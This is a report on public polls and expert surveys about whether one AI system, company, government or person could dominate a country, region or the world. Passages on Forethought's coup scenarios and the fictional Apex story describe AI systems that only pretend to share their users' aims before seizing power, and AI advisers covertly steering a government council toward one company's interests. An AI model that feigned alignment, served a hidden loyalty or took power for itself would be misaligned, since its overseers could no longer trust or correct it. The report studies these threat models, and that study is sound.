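# Fears that one AI will dominate a region or the world: how public and expert concerns compare

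## What counts as domination by one AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as translating a contract or flying a drone. As this software grows more capable, many people worry that one AI system, or whoever runs it, could gain control over a country, a continent or the world. Philosophers wrote about this possibility at least two decades ago.

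The fear that one AI will dominate includes several different claims. One person who expects AI to take over may mean a machine that ignores its makers, while another may mean a technology company that no government dares to cross. One of them could be right and the other wrong, and settling each case would require different evidence. The claims differ in who would hold the power and how far it would reach.

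### Who would hold the power

Power could end up with an AI system, a company, a government or a single person. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power in societies that use AI, uses a similar list of AI, the state, enterprises and people. According to the paper, AI currently exerts power most visibly by shaping what people accept as fact and how they interpret it. This influence over belief can feed other kinds of power, but it is far less than command of an army.

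*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how small groups might seize states, includes a case in which the AI itself ends up in charge. Plotters stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their aims, and the systems later take power for themselves. In a fictional story from *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a company holds power instead. The company, Apex AI, supplies security systems, data analysis and AI advisers to the council that runs American AI development, and the advisers repeatedly steer the council's decisions in the company's favour.

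*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a government could dominate if it alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every intellectual task. It would gain a "strategic monopoly" on power that left rival states subject to its will. Forethought imagines a single person holding the power, a head of state who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else.

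In the last three examples, the AI is a tool of its operator, the person, company or government that decides how to use it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that human power and AI power can't be cleanly separated, since many scenarios involve some of both. A workable test is whether the operator or the system prevails when the two conflict. As long as the operator can correct the system or switch it off, the operator holds the power, however much of the work the machine does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that AI can change who has power over whom even when it doesn't act independently and behaves exactly as its operators intend. A perfectly obedient AI system therefore doesn't protect people from a bad operator.

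### How far it would reach

At its narrowest, domination covers a single market. In the Apex story, a merger would give one firm 60% of the compute behind American AI, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run it. An officer who captured the capital with autonomous weapons would control a country. A state that supplied the AI in its neighbours' ministries and power grids, and could shut it off at will, might dominate a region without military force. At its widest, domination covers the world. Forethought points to the country that leads AI development, currently the United States and possibly China later. If that country gained extreme dominance over all others, whoever had seized it in a coup could in effect control the rest.

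Forethought and 80,000 Hours both discuss control of one state and control of the world but not control of a region, although people commonly include "a continent" when they describe the fear. Gaining control at one scale does not automatically bring control at the next. 80,000 Hours notes that no institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government, so someone who seized one institution may still be far from controlling the world. According to the same briefing, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion, or roughly 0.6% of a world product of $110 trillion. That percentage overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of goods from suppliers and gross domestic product does not count those goods twice.

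### The terms and where they fall

Writers on the subject use a small set of terms, and each sits differently on the two scales.

| Term | Meaning | Holder | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | A shift of economic, political or military control into fewer hands, with fewer checks on those who hold it | Any | Any |
| AI-enabled coup | An illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group, which advanced AI makes possible | One person or a few people | A country |
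| AI takeover | Control passes to AI systems that pursue goals no person gave them | AI systems | Usually the world, though a smaller takeover is conceivable |
| Gradual disempowerment | People lose influence step by step as AI replaces their labour and judgement, without any single seizure of power | No single holder | The world |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals | Any | The world |
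| Singleton | A world order with one decision-making agency at the top | Any, including a whole electorate | The world |

Concentration of power is the broadest of these terms and a matter of degree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies it within and between countries, and to wealth as well as military force. The term does not imply disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that anyone who claims concentration leads to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment still has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. 80,000 Hours uses its own term, AI-enabled power concentration, only for the extreme case in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future.

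In an AI-enabled coup, people use AI to seize power. Forethought thinks the most likely coup leaders are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. It traces the danger to AI workforces that obey one leader, exclusive access to the strongest systems, and secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. A system with a secret loyalty can appear to have escaped human control while obeying someone, so an outside observer could easily mistake a coup for an AI takeover.

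Gradual disempowerment fits the fear of a single dominant AI least well, because many competing AI systems and institutions could together leave people without influence while none of them dominates the others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with abrupt takeover and argues that it needs no coordinated power-seeking by anyone. In the end state the paper describes, people everywhere are permanently "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". 80,000 Hours distinguishes gradual disempowerment from extreme concentration of power. Even the most extreme concentration, as it defines the term, leaves some humans in charge, whereas gradual disempowerment could eventually leave none.

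### Bostrom's singleton

The word singleton comes from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

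The definition doesn't specify what kind of agency a singleton must be. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. If all advanced societies came to share the same basic values, or adopted a single moral code and enforced it on one another, Bostrom would count the result as an agency too, even though nobody ruled. A singleton may contain many different people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and their elected representatives may choose its goals. A machine singleton might be almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. World government is therefore one of many types of singleton, and a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within its reach.

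These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that is ruinous for everyone in it. Bostrom therefore holds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. His main objection to creating one is that, if it turned out badly, there would be no other states to limit the damage. When a single state adopts ruinous policies today, other states can overtake it, some of its people can emigrate, and ideas from abroad can seep in. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, but he called the question open. That trend does not show when a singleton would form, or whether a machine or a parliament would run it. Predicting a singleton is also different from predicting tyranny, because the fear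 concerns only singletons in which nearly everyone has lost their say.

A decisive strategic advantage is a capacity, whereas a singleton is a form of order. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition of the advantage, a level sufficient for "complete world domination", and adds the stricter condition that the holder must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. A state could have such a lead and decline to use it, and no singleton would form. A singleton could also form by agreement, without any such lead. The paper uses "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom did, to mean a self-improving machine that has outrun all rivals, and it classifies international treaties against such machines as part of the opposite scenario, a "multipolar" world. On Bostrom's definition, a treaty that bound every state tightly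 enough might itself create a singleton.

### Market share and political control

Political control means making and enforcing rules for people who never agreed to them. A company can have most of a market and very little political control. If one developer made nine-tenths of the AI sales in a country, it could raise prices and deprive its competitors of revenue, but parliament could still tax it, a court could still fine it, and a competition authority could still break it up.

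*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the supply chains behind AI, finds that the power that matters at the start of the chain belongs to a country with a near-monopoly over refining. The country exercises this power through an export licence, where a firm would use a price. The licence works because the state has customs officers and courts to enforce it. The study also finds that concentration rises further back along the chain, from the models towards their inputs. This matters for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them. Publishing a model lets more people use it but doesn't change who owns the chips and data centres.

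To turn market share into political control, a company would need customers who cannot leave, including the government, and a way to use their dependence to control decisions. *Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that a firm which dominates its market can afford political influence and has good reason to seek it, and that economic and political concentration then reinforce each other. AI could strengthen this cycle, according to 80,000 Hours, because a government that got most of its taxes from AI companies would lose its economic reason to look after citizens whose work it no longer needed. The state's checks on the company would also have to fail. In the Apex story, the president proposes to block the firm's merger, but the proposal is dropped after the council's economic models forecast collapse if he does. By then the council runs on Apex's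 systems, which are covertly furthering the firm's interests. The story is fiction and proves nothing about likelihood, but it illustrates how market power becomes political control when the state can no longer overrule the company, whatever the company's market share.

### Who answers, and what the questions can measure

Research on these fears divides respondents into "the public" and "experts", but neither group is uniform. The better surveys of the public use representative samples, which match a population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. Others use online panels of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires for money. Weighting can make a panel resemble the population on the traits researchers record, but it cannot remove every difference between people who join panels and those who do not.

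Expert opinion, as studies report it, depends a good deal on which experts were asked. They may be AI researchers, policy specialists, forecasters or executives. Researchers know the systems but may know little about how states fall, and executives have products to sell and regulators to persuade. Forecasters qualify by their record of accurate prediction, whatever their field. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists from 37 countries, 79% of them from Europe or North America. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Some volunteered through a public form, and the team acknowledges that such volunteers may worry more about AI than their colleagues do. The team also cites earlier research in which subject experts often gave much higher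 probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", the forecasters with the best records.

The form of the question matters as much. A closed question, which offers fixed answers, can measure how many people choose each one and whether that share differs between groups or over time. It cannot show whether people had thought of a danger before seeing it listed. An open-ended question, which people answer in their own words, measures what comes to mind unprompted. Many people may select a danger from a list even if few would mention it unprompted, so percentages from the two kinds of question are not comparable.

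In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 panellists completed all three. After each of the first two, panellists saw how the others had answered and why, and could revise their own ratings. The method can measure what experts believe after hearing each other's reasons, and where they still disagree, but it cannot make the resulting probabilities accurate. Saeri and colleagues describe theirs as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

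Repeating a broad question over several rounds also cannot make it more specific. The item closest to the fear of domination in that study is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which covers the concentration of power and resources in certain entities or groups and the resulting inequality. It does not specify who would hold the power or how far that power would extend, so an expert who expects a few companies to grow very rich and an expert who expects a dictatorship could give it the same high rating.

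## What does the public fear?

Polls on the dangers of AI usually ask about a particular holder of power, such as AI systems, technology companies, governments or people who misuse the technology. Most questions are closed, and pollsters add up the respondents who say they are concerned. These totals are less precise than they look because they depend heavily on the wording, sample and date, as Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes.

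### AI itself

Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, the American polling company Verasight asked 1,509 US adults how concerned they were about several AI issues, including "AI dominating humans". Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% were concerned about this (21% extremely, 20% very and 28% somewhat). Another 25% were not at all concerned, and 5% said they were unfamiliar with the topic.

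Three of the four ratings on this scale counted as concern. Verasight offered no "not very concerned" option, so people who were slightly worried had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all". If only the two strongest ratings count, the share who were concerned falls to 41%. The phrase "dominating humans" is also vague and could mean anything from a machine that commands an army to chatbots that do most of the office work.

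YouGov has polled an online panel about human extinction, a more extreme outcome than domination. On 5–7 March 2025, it asked 1,132 US adult citizens how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37% were very or somewhat concerned and 49% were not. YouGov repeated the question with 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026, and its *AI* (2026) reports that 45% were concerned. Each survey has a margin of error of about four points, so the margin on the difference is about five and a half, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the eight-point rise.

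A wider belief in superhuman machines doesn't explain it either, because the share who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or likely to become so, fell from 60% to 54% over the same year.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of US adults that the Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September 2026, found much more concern with a milder statement. In it, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, a total of 73% against YouGov's 45% six months earlier. It is easier to worry about a potential threat than about a definite end. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. News may have mattered too, since Quinnipiac introduces its results with recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which carry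 out tasks on their own and slip out of their makers' control. The two surveys differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed.

Fear of extinction differs from fear of domination, because an AI that ruled the world might keep people alive, and a catastrophe could kill everyone without an AI taking power. Survey questions about who should make decisions are closer to the fear of domination. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 80% were concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and the share who were very concerned had risen from 47% to 57% in a year. On decisions about deadly force,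 53% trusted military leaders more than the military's AI systems, while 3% trusted the AI systems more.

The answers show that very few Americans would willingly give AI authority over people, but not how many expect AI to take it. Someone who thinks a machine uprising is nonsense may still want a human judge to decide on parole.

### Companies and governments

In March 2025 YouGov also listed fifteen possible effects of AI and asked how concerned people were about each. 74% were concerned about "the concentration of power in technology companies" (43% very and 31% somewhat), and 76% were concerned about an increase in the power of surveillance states. Both totals changed little over the following year.

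People were alarmed about everything on the list, so a total of 74% does not show particular alarm about companies. Even the item that worried them least, the reinforcement of societal biases, had a total of 64%. Ranked by the share of people who were very concerned, company power came tenth of the fifteen items in both years, well behind deepfakes (fabricated video and audio), political propaganda and the loss of privacy. Surveillance states came seventh in 2025 and sixth in 2026.

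Some of this worry applies to technology in general. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 US adult citizens about the effects of technology and published the answers in *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) and an article, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*. The totals are close to those for the AI questions, although the wording differs slightly (for example, "corporate power" instead of power in technology companies).

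| Very or somewhat concerned about | AI, March 2025 | AI, March–April 2026 | Technology in general, February–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of companies | 74% | 74% | 70% |
| State surveillance | 76% | 75% | 76% |
| End of the human race | 37% | 45% | 41% |

If people worry about corporate power at nearly the same rate whether or not the question mentions AI, the AI question partly measures their opinion of big companies. The same reasoning applies to surveillance. To separate concern about AI from these broader concerns, a poll would have to ask the same people both versions of the question, with and without AI.

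From 12 to 15 June 2026, Fox News pollsters asked 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 52% chose Big Tech and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% chose big government.

The five-point lead in 2026 could be a tie, because each share has a margin of error of three points and the gap between them has a margin of about six. The change since 2019 is far too large to be sampling error. Donald Trump was president in both years, so a new party in the White House can't be the simple explanation. Chris Anderson, one of the two pollsters, attributes the change to AI's arrival in daily life and to doubts about how much power has gathered in institutions the public can't hold to account.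 He may be right, but voters were judging "Big Tech", which also includes social media, online shopping and phones. The poll also offered no option for people who fear companies and governments acting together, as when a state depends on one firm's AI.

Few people seem to have a particular company in mind. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 US adults answering questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April 2026. It named six AI developers and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say because, according to the report, they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Those who did have opinions talked about ethical conduct, surveillance, and whether a company puts profit ahead of the public.

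### People with AI, or AI alone

Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they worried more about AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or about autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Human use of AI was the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous agents were for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% gave no opinion. The question covered any kind of harm, so the 52% includes people who were thinking of fraudsters as well as people who were thinking of dictators.

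In October 2025, researchers from the website Clearer Thinking recruited 403 people in the United States through an online platform and showed them sixteen concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order. Participants rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., ranks the concerns by average rating, with misinformation first and scams second. Four of the other concerns describe some form of rule or control.

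| Rank of 16 | Concern | What participants read, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Regimes or powerful entities use AI for mass surveillance, manipulation and suppression |
| 5 | Concentration of power | A few individuals, companies or governments monopolise advanced AI and gain disproportionate control over society |
| 7 | Ceding control to AI | AI runs more and more of society, and people have less say over decisions and the future |
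| 13 | Superintelligence | AI far surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully |

This ranking agrees with Quinnipiac's result. Participants worried most about a human ruler with AI and less about people gradually losing their say to machines. A superintelligent machine with power over civilisation was near the bottom of the ranking. But only AI suffering averaged clearly below "somewhat concerned", so participants did still worry about superintelligence.

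Some of the ranks are uncertain. Travis M. gives each average a 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals for authoritarian control and concentration of power don't overlap, so the order of those two is fairly reliable. Further down, the intervals for many neighbouring items do overlap, and the gap between fifth and seventh place may not reflect a real difference.

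The ranking also reflects how real each danger seemed. The longer text on authoritarian control, which half the participants read, mentioned that Chinese police had used facial recognition to find a man in a stadium crowd. The definition of superintelligence, which everyone read, called it a "hypothetical scenario". People may rate a danger low because they don't believe in it, even if they think it would be the worst of all if it happened.

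### How much of each fear is general worry

People who scored high on one of the sixteen concerns tended to score high on the rest. Travis M. measured this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden traits that could explain the pattern in many answers. One factor accounted for about half of the variance in people's ratings across all sixteen items. Travis M. interprets this factor as an overall level of concern about AI.

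The study's second piece of evidence is the correlations between pairs of concerns. A correlation of 0 means that two ratings have no straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The average over all pairs was 0.48. This is nearly the same finding as the first, because if every pair of the sixteen ratings correlated at exactly 0.48, the largest factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16, or 51%, of the variance. The two results therefore support each other less than two independent tests would.

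A high score on one fear therefore partly reflects general worry. Someone who gives concentration of power a 4 may have thought about monopolies, or may give a 4 to nearly everything involving AI. At the average correlation, one rating accounts for only about 23% of the variance in another (0.48 squared), so people do differ in which dangers worry them. But the 69% who told Verasight they were concerned about AI dominating humans must include some who would have been just as concerned about almost any danger on the list.

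Some people pick high numbers on any scale, and the common factor might reflect that habit rather than anxiety about AI. All sixteen items were worries about AI, so the study can't separate the two. Including unrelated worries, such as road accidents, would have helped. The problem affects the ranks less, because someone who rates every item high raises all sixteen averages together and leaves their order mostly unchanged.

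Clearer Thinking also tested whether describing the concerns in more detail changed how worried people were. It randomly assigned 200 participants to read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and 203 to read the same sentence followed by a longer account with examples. Some of the longer accounts were alarming, such as the one on superintelligence, which raised the possibility of a billion tireless AI systems working together and of the end of all life on Earth. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the group that read the longer accounts, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Travis M. concludes that giving people more detail is unlikely to skew surveys of this kind by much.

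That conclusion applies only to length. Both groups read the same opening definition and used the same scale, so the experiment didn't test the effect of changing the claim itself, such as from a potential threat to survival to the end of the human race. Most participants also already felt informed, with 74% reporting at least moderate knowledge of AI.

### Lists of dangers and people's own words

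Fewer people mention machine domination when nobody suggests it to them. In the June 2026 Fox News survey, voters described their feelings about AI. The most common answers were that it was innovative or helpful and that it was a bad idea, at 14% each. Another 12% were cautious, 10% said they were afraid or that AI was dangerous, 5% mentioned jobs, and 1% mentioned fears from science fiction.

That 1% is far below Verasight's 69%, but it doesn't show that hardly anybody fears domination by AI. Closed and open-ended questions usually produce different results, and the Fox answers describe voters' overall feelings about AI, not just their fears. The Fox categories add up to about 91%, which suggests that each reply was put in a single category, so a voter with several worries would have been counted under only one. Some of the 10% who were afraid or called AI dangerous may also have been thinking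 of machines in charge.

Slingshot Strategies got a similar result from spoken answers. It asked, "Broadly speaking, can you say how you feel about artificial intelligence?" A third of respondents were concerned but had mixed feelings, and the most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. Only a few people said, unprompted, that even AI's builders didn't seem to be in control of it.

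People bring up control more readily when they are talking about AI companies. YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans what they wanted these companies to know, and people said they wanted AI to stay safe, transparent and "firmly under human control". Long-term existential risk was one of the thirteen themes in their answers. The respondents had chosen to talk to an AI interviewer and don't represent the country, so their answers show that some people raise the subject themselves, but not how many.

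The Slingshot survey also shows how framing can reverse an answer. Interviewers first told respondents that the developer Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, then asked about AI in war. Most respondents were opposed. The next question described how the US military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, at a pace impossible without it, and a plurality supported this. The first question presented AI as a power that might turn on respondents, and the second as a tool their own side had used against an enemy. A survey on domination could produce the same swing, depending on whether respondents imagined the AI in their own government's hands or a rival's.

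The image of the rebellious machine is much older than any of these polls. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what people imagine about AI into four pairs, each a hope with a matching fear:

- Immortality, and the fear of losing one's humanity along the way.
- A life of ease without work, and the fear of becoming obsolete.
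- Gratification of every desire, and the fear that people will no longer need one another.
- Dominance over others through AI, and the fear of an uprising in which it turns on its makers.

Each hope can turn into its paired fear if people lose control of the AI. In the last pair, AI gives its owner power over other people while the owner controls it, but endangers the owner too if that control fails. Everyone else has reason to worry in both cases, but popular stories are mostly about the AI uprising. That may be why people think of rule by machines as science fiction but see government surveillance as a present danger.

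### Reasons not to build advanced AI

In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, respondents were almost equally concerned about concentration of power and loss of control. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. They first read about "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and later about "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work. For each type, they judged whether each of several risks was a good or bad reason not to develop it.

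Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that 63% of respondents considered a massive concentration of wealth and power a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 64% said the same of systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways. For superhuman AI, 65% cited the concentration of power in whoever creates it, while 66% cited systems that become impossible to control and 66% cited possible human extinction. These one-point gaps are within the survey's 2.2-point margin of error. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents extinction, enfeeblement and concentration of power as the top reasons, but every reason listed for superhuman AI drew between 61% and 66%.

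Superintelligence ranked thirteenth in Clearer Thinking's survey, but loss of control and extinction tied for first in this one. The questions explain much of the difference. People's concern about a danger depends on how likely they think it is, but they can call extinction an excellent reason not to build something even if they think it very unlikely. Respondents to this survey had also just read that many AI researchers believed superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that such systems could outmanoeuvre human organisations. The text mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks, and two-thirds of respondents thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

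The institute's position is a reason to read its summary carefully. The institute calls the results a "clear mandate" for policymakers, which is an advocate's conclusion and doesn't follow from the percentages alone. The figures are easier to trust because Bryson Gillette published them with the descriptions and the range of answers.

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do, and high scorers were more likely to share these fears. Among high scorers, 75% thought the concentration of power in the creators of superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, compared with 48% of low scorers. For extinction, the shares were 79% and 48%. Clearer Thinking found no relation between knowledge and concern, but it asked people to rate their own knowledge. Self-rating seems less reliable than a test, because Bryson Gillette's self-described experts and frequent users tended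 to answer much as the low scorers did.

Even so, knowledge may not explain the difference. Low scorers were also less enthusiastic about the benefits. 68% of them considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. Some low scorers may have read the questions less closely or held weaker opinions about both the risks and the benefits.

### Outside the United States

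The broadest international evidence on loss of control comes from Public First, a British research firm that polled more than 18,000 people in fifteen countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. The most common fears included job losses, loss of human control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". This suggests that the idea of AI taking charge is familiar to people well beyond America.

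General attitudes to AI varied widely between countries. Pessimists about AI's effect on society outnumbered optimists by the widest margin in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Optimists had their largest lead in Nigeria, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. The sample did not include China, but Dreksler and colleagues had already found that people in China and India were often more positive about AI than people in Western countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Southeast Asians as consistently the most optimistic.

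Optimism of this kind is a poor guide to the fear of domination. Two surveys, each covering 37 countries, were published five days apart in September 2026. The first, from the Pew Research Center, reported pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The second, from the polling company Gallup, reported that optimism outweighed concern, though worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). More adults felt positive than negative in 34 of the 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People can like a technology and still expect it to take their jobs, so they could also like it and still fear whoever controls it.

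Public First did ask about the worst outcomes in a second poll, conducted for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September 2026. It surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. According to a Ukrainian-language account, irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% thought that destruction was almost certain and 26% thought the risk was moderate. As with Verasight's scale, the headline range counts people who chose the middle answer as alarmed. All six countries are Western and rich, so the poll can't show whether people in more optimistic countries share the fear.

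The evidence from China, India and Africa is thus mostly about whether people think AI will be good for society, and little of it covers who might use AI to rule. Dreksler and colleagues call the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in research on attitudes to AI and warn against applying Western findings elsewhere. The question of who might rule may matter most in countries that import their AI. A Nigerian who welcomes the technology might still object to depending on a foreign supplier, and a question about AI's effect on society wouldn't reveal this.

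None of these results concerns one AI system ruling a country, a continent or a region. Fox News asked about threats to the nation, while Verasight, YouGov and Quinnipiac referred to humans, the human race or humanity. One of Clearer Thinking's longer descriptions comes closest to the idea of a single ruler, suggesting that a person who controlled a superintelligence might control the entire world. About half of the 403 participants read it, but they were rating superintelligence in general, including the chance that nobody could control it.

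## What do experts expect?

Pollsters mostly ask the public how worrying a danger is, while researchers who survey experts often also ask how likely it is. A percentage depends on what the question counts as harm just as much as a level of worry does, though it sounds more exact. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which ran in late 2025 and appeared in June 2026, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from "power centralization" within five years at 18%.

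### How the Delphi panel made its ratings

The team recruited the 272 panellists in four ways. It wrote to people in a database compiled from conferences, publications and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for volunteers, and approached others through professional networks. It could track responses only for the first two groups, in which 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. About 40% of the panel came through the form or the networks, and nobody knows how many others saw those invitations but did not respond.

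The list of 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Panellists read a standard definition of each risk. They rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The levels were negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5), and a guide described them for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, and damage to rights and democratic norms. Severe harm went up to a million deaths or a loss of $10 billion. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm to a whole civilisation. Losses between $10 billion and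 $100 billion fitted no level, because the team had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a trial run without raising the limit for severe harm.

Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies.

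The panel's mean severity for power centralization was 3.47 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A score this high can leave most of the probability below catastrophe. For example, a hypothetical expert who assigned 5% to negligible harm, 13% to minor, 30% to substantial, 34% to severe and 18% to catastrophic would have a mean of exactly 3.47, though other distributions would give the same result.

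In the second and third rounds, the survey filled in each panellist's earlier answers and kept them unless the panellist changed them. This saved time but may have discouraged people from revising.

### Where power centralization ranked

Power centralization came fourth of the 24 risks by mean severity. The five highest were almost level.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
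|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or cyber-offence | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within this group means little, because the scores span only 0.05 points and the intervals for catastrophe overlap. The intervals account only for chance differences between samples of experts, not for the possibility that the whole panel could be wrong in the same direction.

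With mitigations, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about ten points to 7%, while their estimate for power centralization fell by seven points to 11%, even though it had started higher. Saeri and colleagues warn that highly rated risks have more room to fall, but that can't explain why the lower of these two fell further. The experts may have thought it easier to slow a race than to redistribute power once somebody has it. The comparison is uncertain because partly different people rated the two risks.

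One panellist called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the ones best placed to capture its benefits. This advantage reinforces itself and would be hard to reverse with technical fixes alone.

The experts also judged who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralization. For nearly all the risks, they gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is awkward for the risk of concentrated power, because a developer or government could be the one that gains the power.

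All the panellists, whatever their field, then chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Power centralization came second with 23.5%, nearly twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if people had picked at random. But more than three-quarters of the panel left power centralization out of their top three.

### What the 18% does not mean

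The 18% is for a category that also covers benefits being shared unfairly, which can happen without anyone seizing control. It is therefore not the probability that one AI, or one operator, will dominate the world by 2030.

The threshold for catastrophe is also low compared with world domination. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. An expert could expect AI monopolies to overcharge customers by that much over five years without expecting any government to fall.

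The 18% includes domination, because the guide listed "authoritarian lock-in" among the catastrophic outcomes. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in may belong at a different level, closer to an outcome with more than 100 million deaths. But each expert gave one set of probabilities for the whole category, so nobody can work out how much of the 18% is about lock-in and how much is about money.

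The severity ratings for power centralization came from specialists in that risk, who may worry more about their own subject. The question about top concerns is a partial check on this, since everyone could choose from all 24 risks. Power centralization still came second on that question.

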